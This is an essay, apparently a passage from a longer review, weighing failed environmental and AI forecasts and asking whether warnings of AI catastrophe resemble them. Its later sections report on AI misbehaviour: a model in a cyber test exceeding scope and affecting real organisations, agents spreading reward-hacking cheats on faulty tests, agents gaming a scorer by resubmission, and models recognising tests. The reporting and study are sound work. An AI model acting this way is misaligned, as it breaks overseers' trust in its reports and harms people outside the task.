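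In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected to an earlier version of the review, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). He argued that it labelled uncertain risks as "real", for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as facts. Such labelling could explain why the review found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently.

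Cox's criticism casts more doubt on the count of four false alarms than on the case against the lists. About 29 of the 88 cases were undecided. If half of those turned out to be false alarms, the total would be about 19, or roughly a fifth, which is still a minority of the cases critics had chosen as examples of needless fear. The review tested whether the risks were real but did not test any dates, so it cannot show how often dated warnings come true on time.

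Lists of failed predictions also leave out correct warnings that were ignored. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), which contains the review, is mostly about such warnings. Its cases include leaded petrol and mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, according to the research institute IISD (2013). In 1925 the American physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that leaded petrol would slowly poison the public. The United States began to phase it out only in the 1970s, and the last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021. Researchers at Kumamoto University traced Minamata disease to mercury in 1959, but the factory responsible kept discharging it until 1968.

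Neither warning had a famous deadline, so neither could appear on a list of missed dates. In both cases, the poison caused illness in few steps, and some people were already ill. But the agency chose its cases because the warnings were ignored, so these cases cannot show how often warnings are right either.

### The demand for stories of doom

*The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an April 2026 essay by Ben Landau-Taylor in Palladium, treats the same history as a reason for suspicion. It argues that since the First World War, Western societies have had a steady appetite for stories in which technology destroys civilization. In its account, careful thinkers describe a danger that is possible in principle. Some of them then describe vividly how it could happen within a decade or two, and activists and journalists drop the caveats. After waiting "about twenty or thirty years", people lose interest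 and move on to another danger, most recently AI.

The essay is right that the step from "possible" to "soon" is often the weakest part of a warning, as it was with Y2K and the 12-year climate deadline. But it gives no data to support its figure of twenty or thirty years. Public boredom is also poor evidence about a slow danger, since carbon dioxide would keep warming the planet even if everyone lost interest in it.

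The essay also says the normal operation of industry solved pollution, but it notes that most wealthy countries required the necessary equipment in the 1970s. To the extent that those laws responded to warnings, the harm was "averted".

One of the essay's best examples is only half a failure. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin said the next war would wipe out European civilization, mainly through bombing. War came seven years later and bombers did destroy whole cities, but Baldwin had greatly overestimated the harm. By the essay's estimate, the war killed about 7% of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century.

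An appetite for doom helps explain why weak warnings become famous, but it would help sound ones spread too. That is a good reason to ignore a warning's popularity when judging it. The essay itself accepts that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits.

### Where the questions give no clear answer

The questions work best for gradual harms with a measurable driver. They work worst for nuclear war, because researchers do not agree on what drives it and there are no partial nuclear wars to count. The questions also cannot settle how much economic disruption Y2K would have caused without repairs.

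Sometimes the answers conflict. For a collapse of the Atlantic circulation, the driver is rising and the mechanism is plausible, but models give different results on whether and when it would happen. *The Limits to Growth* warned about both scarce metals and pollution, which need separate answers because people have a strong reason to replace scarce metals and a much weaker one to limit pollution.

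A more general weakness is that these questions come from cases whose outcomes are already known. Six yes-or-no questions allow 64 sets of answers, so we would expect them to be able to sort eight cases. Some of the questions have separate support, such as the arithmetic of long chains and Tetlock's much larger sample. A proper test would be to write down the answers for a new set of warnings before anyone knows how they turn out.

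## AI forecasts that missed their dates

Most AI forecasts that have missed their dates are timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Many older timelines gave dates that were too early, and many recent ones gave dates that were too late. A timeline is not in itself a warning, because a machine that can do any job could do good, harm or both. Forecasts that AI would cause a catastrophe by a certain date are much rarer.

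### The first forecasts

AI became a field of research in 1956, and within a few years some of its founders were predicting machines as capable as people.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | A computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997 |
| Herbert Simon, 1960 | Machines will be capable of "any work that a man can do" | 1980 | They still cannot do all of it |
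| I. J. Good, 1962 | Machines will bring an "explosive development in science" | 1978 | They did not |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" | Within a generation | It was still unsolved in the 1990s |
| Marvin Minsky, 1970 (he denied saying it) | A machine will have the general intelligence of an average person | 1973 to 1978 | No such machine existed |
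| I. J. Good, 1970 | A machine will far surpass any human intellect | About 1994, give or take ten years | No such machine existed by 2004 |

The British mathematician I. J. Good pushed his forecast later over time. In 1962 he expected an intelligence explosion in 16 years, or about 1978. In 1965 he called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" in the twentieth century, and in 1970 he expected one in 24 years, or about 1994.

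Muehlhauser (2016), who traced such forecasts to their original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that people often exaggerate the early hype. Simon's forecast about human work is usually dated to 1965 but comes from a 1960 essay. In the same passage, Simon predicted that people would keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as handling rough surroundings or serving customers face to face. The forecast still failed, but it was less extreme in context, because Simon was predicting what machines would be able to do, not that human work would end.

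Minsky's 1970 forecast comes from an article in *Life* magazine. He said the reporter had made up the quotation, and the article is unreliable in other ways. It calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and it claims that a robot could explore the moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor. But Minsky wrote the 1967 forecast himself, so we know he was optimistic even without the *Life* quotation.

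Other researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years, or after 2022.

Muehlhauser also found that after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as likely to arrive soon. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, which did one narrow job using rules collected from specialists. AI researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984 to warn colleagues about promising too much.

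### A range that runs to 2030

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "the human era will be ended" shortly after. The *Vernor Vinge* entry in Boys Who Cried AI, an online catalogue of AI forecasts, lists this one as refuted in 2023.

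Further down, however, Vinge noted that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and he gave a more specific range. He would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came "before 2005 or after 2030". The catalogue's verdict was therefore premature, as were some critics' verdicts on *The Limits to Growth*. Vinge also thought that progress in computer hardware might level off in the early 2000s if the singularity was not going to happen. It did not level off, and his forecast is still "open".

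### Ninety-five predictions

The best-known study of old AI timelines is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They used a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, for example by taking the middle of a range, and labelled the forecaster an expert or a non-expert.

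Of the 62 expert forecasts, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert forecasts (39%). The fifteen forecasts that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Experts disagreed, often by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had no visible advantage. They suggested this was because people become good at forecasting when they quickly find out whether they were right, and someone forecasting human-level AI may wait decades.

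The forecasts did not support another popular theory, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Most of the 95 dates in the study had not arrived, so Armstrong and Sotala could compare how far ahead people looked but not how accurate they were. A forecaster who said "16 to 25 years" in 2010 meant 2026 to 2035, and could still be right. The study therefore doesn't show that AI is always twenty years away, though it is often cited for that claim. The sample was also narrow. Muehlhauser examined 65 forecasts from a later version of the collection and found that about 70% came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people interviewed by one blogger in 2011 and 2012.

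### AI 2027 and its grades

The most detailed recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published on 3 April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster Eli Lifland, blogger Scott Alexander and others. In the scenario, AI takes over coding early in 2027 and then speeds up AI research so much that it far surpasses people by the end of the year.

Many readers assumed that the authors expected this to happen in 2027. In a note added that November, they explained that 2027 was the single year they had thought most likely, and that their medians were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance of superhuman AI before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative chance first passes 50%. This forecaster sees a 75% chance that 2027 will end without superhuman AI.

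In late 2025 Kokotajlo pushed his estimate back further, which led to press coverage such as eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published a post to correct misunderstandings about how its forecasts had changed.

AI Futures Project's review of its own forecasts, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimates that progress on the numerical predictions ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, but that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

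| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | Up from 72% to 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The scenario reaches the start of 2027 after 21 months. At 65% of that pace, the same progress takes 32 months, so the events of 2027 would run from the end of that year to mid-2029. The group also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it moved those events to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

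The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Counting each one equally gives 75%, but almost half of them were about computing power. By the summer of 2026 the group put the pace at 70 to 90%. It had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been slow, so the new estimate is not strictly comparable with the earlier one.

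Meanwhile, the authors' own forecasts were moving earlier again. The April figures come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | A leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
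| November 2026 | It would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | 2027 | 2027 |

The last milestone, which the group calls a superhuman AI researcher, is harder than the first, so the change was even larger than the dates suggest. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attributes the change mainly to a report by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put it about five months ahead of the scenario.

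Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. The group had overestimated AI progress in 2025 and then underestimated it in 2026.

The new forecast assumes nobody deliberately slows AI down and relies heavily on an uncertain estimate. METR would not have been surprised by a true rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. *AI 2027* is "open" because its main date has not passed.

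### Forecasts that were too slow

Lists of failed AI forecasts include very few that were too pessimistic. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) collects 44 forecasts by 30 people whose deadlines had passed by 28 August 2026. Six are by Elon Musk, including his forecast of a million robotaxis by 2020. Only two of the 44 underestimated AI. The roboticist Rodney Brooks expected the era of deep learning to end by 2020, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus underrated chess computers in the 1960s.

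Part of the imbalance comes from how such lists are compiled. If someone expects a machine by 2020 and it does not appear, the forecast fails on a known date. A forecast of 2050 for a machine that appears in 2025 is wrong by 25 years, but it is easy to overlook because no deadline has passed.

Surveys are a better place to look for forecasts that were too slow, because everyone answers the same questions. Alexander recounts in *Through a Glass Darkly* that Katja Grace asked AI scientists in 2016 when machines would be able to do various tasks, and 352 replied.

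| Task | Median date in the survey | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | Robots were still slower in 2026 |
| Write a good high-school essay | About 2026 | Chatbots could do it by about 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics contest | About 2050 | AI reached this level by 2026 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, including choosing which to prove | About 2060 | By 2026 AI could prove such theorems but was much weaker at choosing them |

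The scientists' forecasts were too early for laundry and too late for mathematics. Their forecasts for AI in general have since moved earlier. In 2022, their median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was about 2060, and a year later it was 2047.

Forecasters also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics over much shorter periods. In 2021 the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on a set of competition problems. The forecasters expected the best model to solve about 13% by June 2022 and about half by 2025, but it solved half in June 2022. In early 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another researcher, gave at least 16%. AI reached the gold standard in July 2025,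 which favoured Yudkowsky's estimate by about two to one.

In 2026 AI moved from contest problems to famous unsolved ones. It solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. In November it proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Armstrong and Sotala had used in 2012 as an example of a problem where nobody could predict when it would be solved. According to *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026), Anthropic also released a proof that month for a problem that computer scientists had treated since the late 1970s as a warm-up for their field's most famous question.

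Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago, even his most sceptical fellow computer scientists would have agreed that the time to panic would be when AI agents escaped containment and AI solved the Clay problems. They gave no date because they thought this was far off. Aaronson says both things have now happened, and complains that many sceptics choose a new test each time AI passes the old one.

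ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, shows how quickly a low score can go out of date. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, which is the fairer comparison with March, and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

AI forecasts have been both too high and too low. In a survey about 2025, forecasters expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88% by the end of the year, but the best actual score was 81%. They also predicted only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned. It can also be hard to judge whether a forecast came true by its deadline. In November 2023, Musk predicted that AI would surpass the smartest human within three years, according to *Timeline of AI timelines*. By November 2026, AI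 could prove theorems that had defeated every mathematician, but it could not do everything a clever person can.

### Changed minds and long waits

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. But on 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

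Progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but three years later they were solving problems that experts had worked on for decades. Patel also cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that AI is good at proving things but has shown little ability to ask deep questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less for AI research. Mathematicians want new ideas more than long lists of settled conjectures, whereas an AI company mostly wants methods that measurably improve its models. Patel's argument therefore depends on how much of AI research consists of well-defined problems whose results are quick to check.

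Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, still expects the automation of all work to take many years. In a conversation with Kokotajlo, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave a median date of 2040 for it and a 10 to 20% chance of an intelligence explosion within three years.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about a feedback loop in which AI finds more efficient ways to use roughly fixed amounts of computing power and data, and the resulting better AI finds further improvements. They differ on how long this can continue before improvements become too hard to find. Kokotajlo thinks the loop is more likely than not to produce an explosion in AI capabilities within three years, while Erdil thinks there is too little evidence for such confidence.

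Erdil still expects progress by the end of 2027, including AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. The laundry date is about five years later than the one in Grace's survey.

### Dated forecasts of catastrophe

A forecaster can expect very capable AI soon without expecting it to hurt anyone. Mowshowitz separates the time until AI has a certain ability from the time until it takes control and from the time until everyone is dead.

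Early warnings of an AI takeover usually had no date. In 1951 Turing wrote that "at some stage" people should expect machines to take control (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

Nobody seems to have compiled a full list of dated forecasts of AI catastrophe. Keenable's catalogue mostly covers self-driving cars, jobs and the arrival of advanced AI. Boys Who Cried AI has 37 records on similar subjects and no category for catastrophe. Effective Altruism Forum member marcel2 asked several people in AI safety whether anyone had collected past predictions of doom from new technology, but did not find such a collection.

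Only two dated forecasts of catastrophe in these and other sources have clearly passed their dates, and only one was about AI. Musk made it in 2014, in an online comment he soon deleted. According to Reese in Entrepreneur, he wrote that the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" was within five years, or "10 years at most". AI had caused no catastrophe by 2024. But Musk did not define "seriously dangerous", and he may have meant only that there would be a risk by then.

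The other forecast was Yudkowsky's. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* reports that in 1999, when he was about 20, he expected advanced nanotechnology "no later than 2010" and thought it would wipe out humanity by default. He hoped AI would arrive first and prevent this. He has since disowned everything he wrote before 2002.

This count is a minimum, since other forecasts may have gone unrecorded, and it would be higher if it included predictions of mass unemployment. But the long list of failed AI timelines contains almost no forecasts of AI catastrophe, so it is little help in judging how reliable those forecasts are.

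Several more recent or longer-range forecasts have yet to come due.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | The human era ends shortly after superhuman intelligence appears | Superhuman intelligence by 2030 |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone | 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Misaligned AI is probably in control, unless companies slow down substantially | Within "a couple years" |
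| Christiano, November 2026 | A one-in-three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government, unless development slows | November 2027 |

Christiano's one-in-three figure comes from Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. It is about what AI could do, although Christiano also sees a meaningful risk that AI will actually take over within 6 to 12 months. At those odds, an uneventful year would be more likely even if he is right. Kokotajlo's forecast will be easier to test if the companies do not slow down, because he thinks loss of control is more likely than not in that case.

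## Which of these patterns the AI misses resemble

The warning about AI combines a claim about capability with a claim about control, and either could be wrong without the other. The first is that AI will match people at nearly every kind of thinking and then surpass them. The second is that people will struggle to control such systems, which could then do catastrophic harm. AI timelines concern only capability, so a missed timeline is direct evidence about the first claim but almost no evidence about the second.

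Suppose the reservoir behind the engineer's dam is still filling. She expects it to be full within ten years and thinks the dam cannot hold that much water. If a dry decade leaves the reservoir half empty, she was wrong about how fast it would fill, but nobody has learned whether the dam can hold a full reservoir.

Someone might see a 40% chance that AI will surpass people by 2030 and a 25% chance that it will then cause a catastrophe, or 10% overall. If 2030 comes without such AI, the 40% looks too high, but nothing has tested the 25%. Years of widespread use of such AI without a disaster would test it.

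A missed timeline may still be slightly relevant to whether people can control AI. A forecaster who was too sure about capability may also be too sure about control, and a delay gives researchers more time to work on the problem. In late 2025, the AI researcher Jeffrey Ladish said, "Thank God we have more time." His was one of 20 interviews for MIT Technology Review that Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces.

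Some people accept the danger but reject the early dates. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismisses timelines of two or three years, but wants much more work on AI safety and thinks even 10 to 20 years is not long. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that the case for concern "isn't about imminence".

Two White House advisers overlooked this distinction after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025. David Sacks said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and Sriram Krishnan said that the idea of imminent human-level AI had been "effectively proven wrong". GPT-5 did not test the control claim, and most of the dates they were dismissing had not yet passed. A year later, prominent forecasters had moved their dates earlier.

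### The comparisons people draw

Recht compares AI forecasts with *The Population Bomb* and World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*. He thinks charts and simulations gave a simple argument about exponential growth undeserved authority, and that AI forecasters now use them the same way. He also cites the scholar Sheila Jasanoff, who argues that turning such questions into numbers lets experts shut other people out of decisions that depend on values.

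AI warnings do resemble the failed ones, but so do some sound warnings. Recht notes that climate activists also argue from exponentials and simulations, and scientists' projections of average warming have mostly held up. The comparison with Ehrlich also requires something that could avert the predicted harm from AI, as new wheat varieties helped avert famine, and Recht does not suggest what that might be.

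Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* compares Ehrlich with Eliezer Yudkowsky because both thought it was almost certainly too late to prevent the disasters they predicted. The criticism of Yudkowsky is fair, since one of Ehrlich's worst mistakes was to claim that nothing could prevent the famines. It applies less well to forecasters such as Kokotajlo and Christiano, who say the danger depends on whether companies slow down.

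Other critics compare AI with nuclear war. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, recalls Hans Morgenthau's forecast of an inescapable third world war and a 1982 best-seller's claim that people would soon have to abolish nuclear weapons or face extinction. Pinker (2026) takes the title *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* from Tom Lehrer's 1959 song about a nuclear holocaust.

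Morgenthau was certain of war, but many AI forecasters give probabilities. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making AI pursue the aims its developers intend, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. According to Pinker, Scott Alexander has put the chance that this ever happens at between a fifth and a third.

Mueller complains that forecasters who say 10% cannot lose, because after a quiet decade they can claim to have been "90 percent right". He has a point, because a quiet decade is only weak evidence against a 10% forecast. If someone starts out thinking the true risk over the decade is equally likely to be 10% or almost zero, ten quiet years should lower their probability that it was 10% only from 50% to 47%.

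Forecasts that give higher odds over shorter periods are easier to test. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who in November 2026 saw a chance of "maybe 20%" that AI would make normal life impossible within a year. If he repeated this forecast every year for five years and normal life continued, someone who began with a 50% belief that he was right should lower it to about 25%.

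Mueller also agrees with a New York Times editorial that people can restrain a dangerous innovation once they decide to. This weakens his case against warnings, because a danger that people restrained counts as "averted", and they may have needed a warning to act.

The simplest comparison is a list. An editorial, Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), responds to Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". It puts this next to three older warnings:

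- Paul Ehrlich's 1970 forecast of 100 to 200 million starvation deaths a year was an event deadline, and it failed.
- Greta Thunberg's 2018 warning, as the editorial quotes it, gave people five years to stop using fossil fuels. That is an action deadline, and it gave no date for the harm.
- Jimmy Carter's 1977 remark that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the 1980s assumed that consumption would keep growing by 5% a year. The editorial leaves out that condition.

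Only Ehrlich's warning is a clear case of a disaster that did not happen by its predicted date, and Coxon's date has not arrived. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, but that is true only if the series leaves out warnings like those about leaded petrol and acid rain.

Lists like these have a more general weakness. In a 2024 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander discusses the argument that AI will be fine because people once feared coffee and coffee was fine. He replies that people also worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol. A critic who uses the coffee example as evidence would have to show that needless fears are more common than neglected dangers. An example the critic went looking for also provides almost no evidence, because everyone already knew that at least one such fear had been groundless.

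Alexander admits that his own side also argues from single historical examples. Russell likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but it is no more evidence that AI is dangerous than the false alarms about coffee are evidence that it is safe.

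### Capability: closer to climate than to peak oil

AI capability depends mainly on the computing power that goes into it, and the two have risen together for decades. Alexander (2026) recalls in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that critics in 2022 mocked GPT-3 for failing to count three trophies on a table. GPT-4 could do it, and in 2026 an OpenAI model slightly beyond GPT-6 solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

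The forecasts from the 1960s that machines would match people within about twenty years were therefore "late" about machines' abilities and largely "mistaken" about the method. Researchers such as Herbert Simon mostly expected to write down the rules of thought, whereas today's systems learn from huge amounts of data. Extra decades of writing rules would probably not have been enough.

Recent AI forecasts have missed in both directions, as the climate projections did, whereas forecasters of famine and of a world oil peak kept expecting the harm too early. But climate modellers could calculate warming from physics already measured in laboratories. AI forecasters mostly extend trends, as Maslowski did to date an ice-free Arctic, so their dates need wide margins.

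In the peak oil comparison, AI sceptics resemble Hubbert. He expected growth in oil output to end, but new techniques restarted it. By Alexander's account, Pinker doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would get much better, and each time it did.

Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a compelling argument for any particular level. The limit could still be near. American oil output fell for 38 years before shale drilling revived it, and AI progress could also stall for a long time if money or new methods ran short.

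Pinker's best argument is that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The record partly supports him, since AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer quickly, and much more slowly at folding laundry. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will surpass people at everything at once, but it gives no reason to expect progress in AI research to stop, because many of the experiments in that field run on computers.

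In the summer of 2025, Marcus listed weaknesses of language models, such as inventing facts and breaking the rules of chess, and wrote that it "beggars belief" that developers would solve them all within 24 to 36 months. People will be able to check this sceptical forecast by the summer of 2028.

AI may already be speeding up its own development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that by July 2026 Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

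The capability claim as a whole is "open", because AI still cannot do everything people can. But its driver is rising, and many of the abilities it predicted have arrived, some earlier than predicted. So climate is the better comparison, and it would remain so after a few more missed dates unless progress also slowed.

### Control: evidence on both sides

Developers call a model misaligned if it pursues aims they did not intend. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this estimate on eight claims, including that the company's models probably lack strong abilities that they could hide, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, models may recognise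 tests more often than the company thinks, and their behaviour could change suddenly as they grow.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

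If AI has not yet caused a catastrophe mainly because current systems are not capable enough, the absence of one so far is weak evidence about more capable systems. That protection will disappear if the forecasts of greater capability are correct.

AI has already caused some trouble outside the laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. The testers did not intend this, but they had deliberately given the model internet access, and its safeguards against hacking were off, so the figure does not measure how often this would happen in ordinary use.

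Groups of AI agents may also behave worse than agents working alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade cheating, and only 7% of agents working alone cheated. Once agents had seen a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% cheated. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and about a third of the agents who saw them still cheated.

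Other results in the study are more reassuring. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 2 did after two warnings from an honest agent. Vaid had also planted the first cheat in most experiments.

The control claim implies that AI will often satisfy the test instead of doing what people want, and most of these agents did that, although cheating on a programming test is very different from seizing power. Claude's record suggests that bad behaviour does not simply increase with ability and that training can make a large difference. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the task.

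The control claim is "open". It has passed some small tests, but for a catastrophe to happen, an AI would also need harmful aims, a way to avoid detection and the means to do great damage, and people would have to fail to stop it. Researchers have studied some of these conditions, but nobody has a good estimate of how likely they are to occur together.

### What could prevent the harm

*Lessons From Peak Oil*, an online summary of a blog post, argues that forecasters of AI catastrophe underrate innovation and people's ability to adapt, as forecasters of an oil peak did. This argument is a reasonable starting point, but it includes no particular technique. The summary also raises the questions of whether people can adapt fast enough to AI and whether feedback always makes things more stable. When oil ran short, its price rose and paid for new drilling, but no price rises automatically when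 AI becomes harder to control. Companies can make money by fixing failures that customers notice, but they have less to gain from looking for failures that nobody has seen.

The closest candidate for an AI equivalent of the Green Revolution is AI that makes other AI safer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten known failures in small models, including deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a model and sent it to a separate system for scoring. Agents kept trying for up to 48 hours.

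The best methods reduced all ten failures, and the improvement carried over to larger models and to a test the agents had never seen. The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers, although the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of a slightly stronger model to a safety score of 65%. The released version scored 72% after Anthropic's full training.

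These results measure a countervailing force, as the 1968 acreage figures for new wheat did. But there is also a parallel to William Paddock's fear of an unknown wheat disease, since Chen and colleagues point out that their agents cannot work on a failure that nobody has learned to measure.

Chen and colleagues also worry that safety could improve more slowly than capability, because some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, which would make each experiment take much longer. Malthus similarly warned that food production would grow more slowly than population, and his warning failed because productivity kept growing fast enough. AI agents also pose a problem that Borlaug did not face when he measured wheat yields. A monitor caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score.

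The Y2K repairs are a less promising comparison. Programmers could fix the date fault and test the result, but AI researchers have no agreed repair for the control problem, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. The reviewers think current models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited. If that is correct, repairs have not yet averted the harm.

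Non-proliferation shows that governments can hold back a dangerous technology for decades. Bomb fuel comes from large plants that inspectors can look for, and the most advanced AI likewise needs large data centres and chips that few companies can make. But most countries never much wanted the bomb, whereas companies and governments badly want AI because it makes money and has many peaceful uses. Restraint would therefore have to work against strong demand, as it did in only a few of the nuclear cases.

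Critics have pointed to innovation and restraint in advance, as economists pointed to substitution in the 1970s. The evidence is better for innovation than for restraint because Chen and colleagues have measured innovation, though only on known failures.

### Where the comparisons run out

AI developers issue many of the warnings and also advance the technology they warn about. Ehrlich, by contrast, did not cause population growth, and climate scientists do not run the coal industry. The nearest precedent is the Manhattan Project scientists who built the first atomic bombs and then founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whose Doomsday Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight in 1947. Unlike AI developers, those scientists did not have a business that depended on building more of what they warned about.

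Some critics conclude that the warnings are a form of marketing. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Ball says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. Companies have a reason to make their products sound powerful, but it is less obvious why they would call them deadly, since firms that spread fear usually direct it at a competitor. In the 1880s, for example, Thomas Edison, who promoted direct current, arranged public electrocutions of animals with his rival's alternating current. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to discount what company staff say, but critics still have to answer the findings of outside testers.

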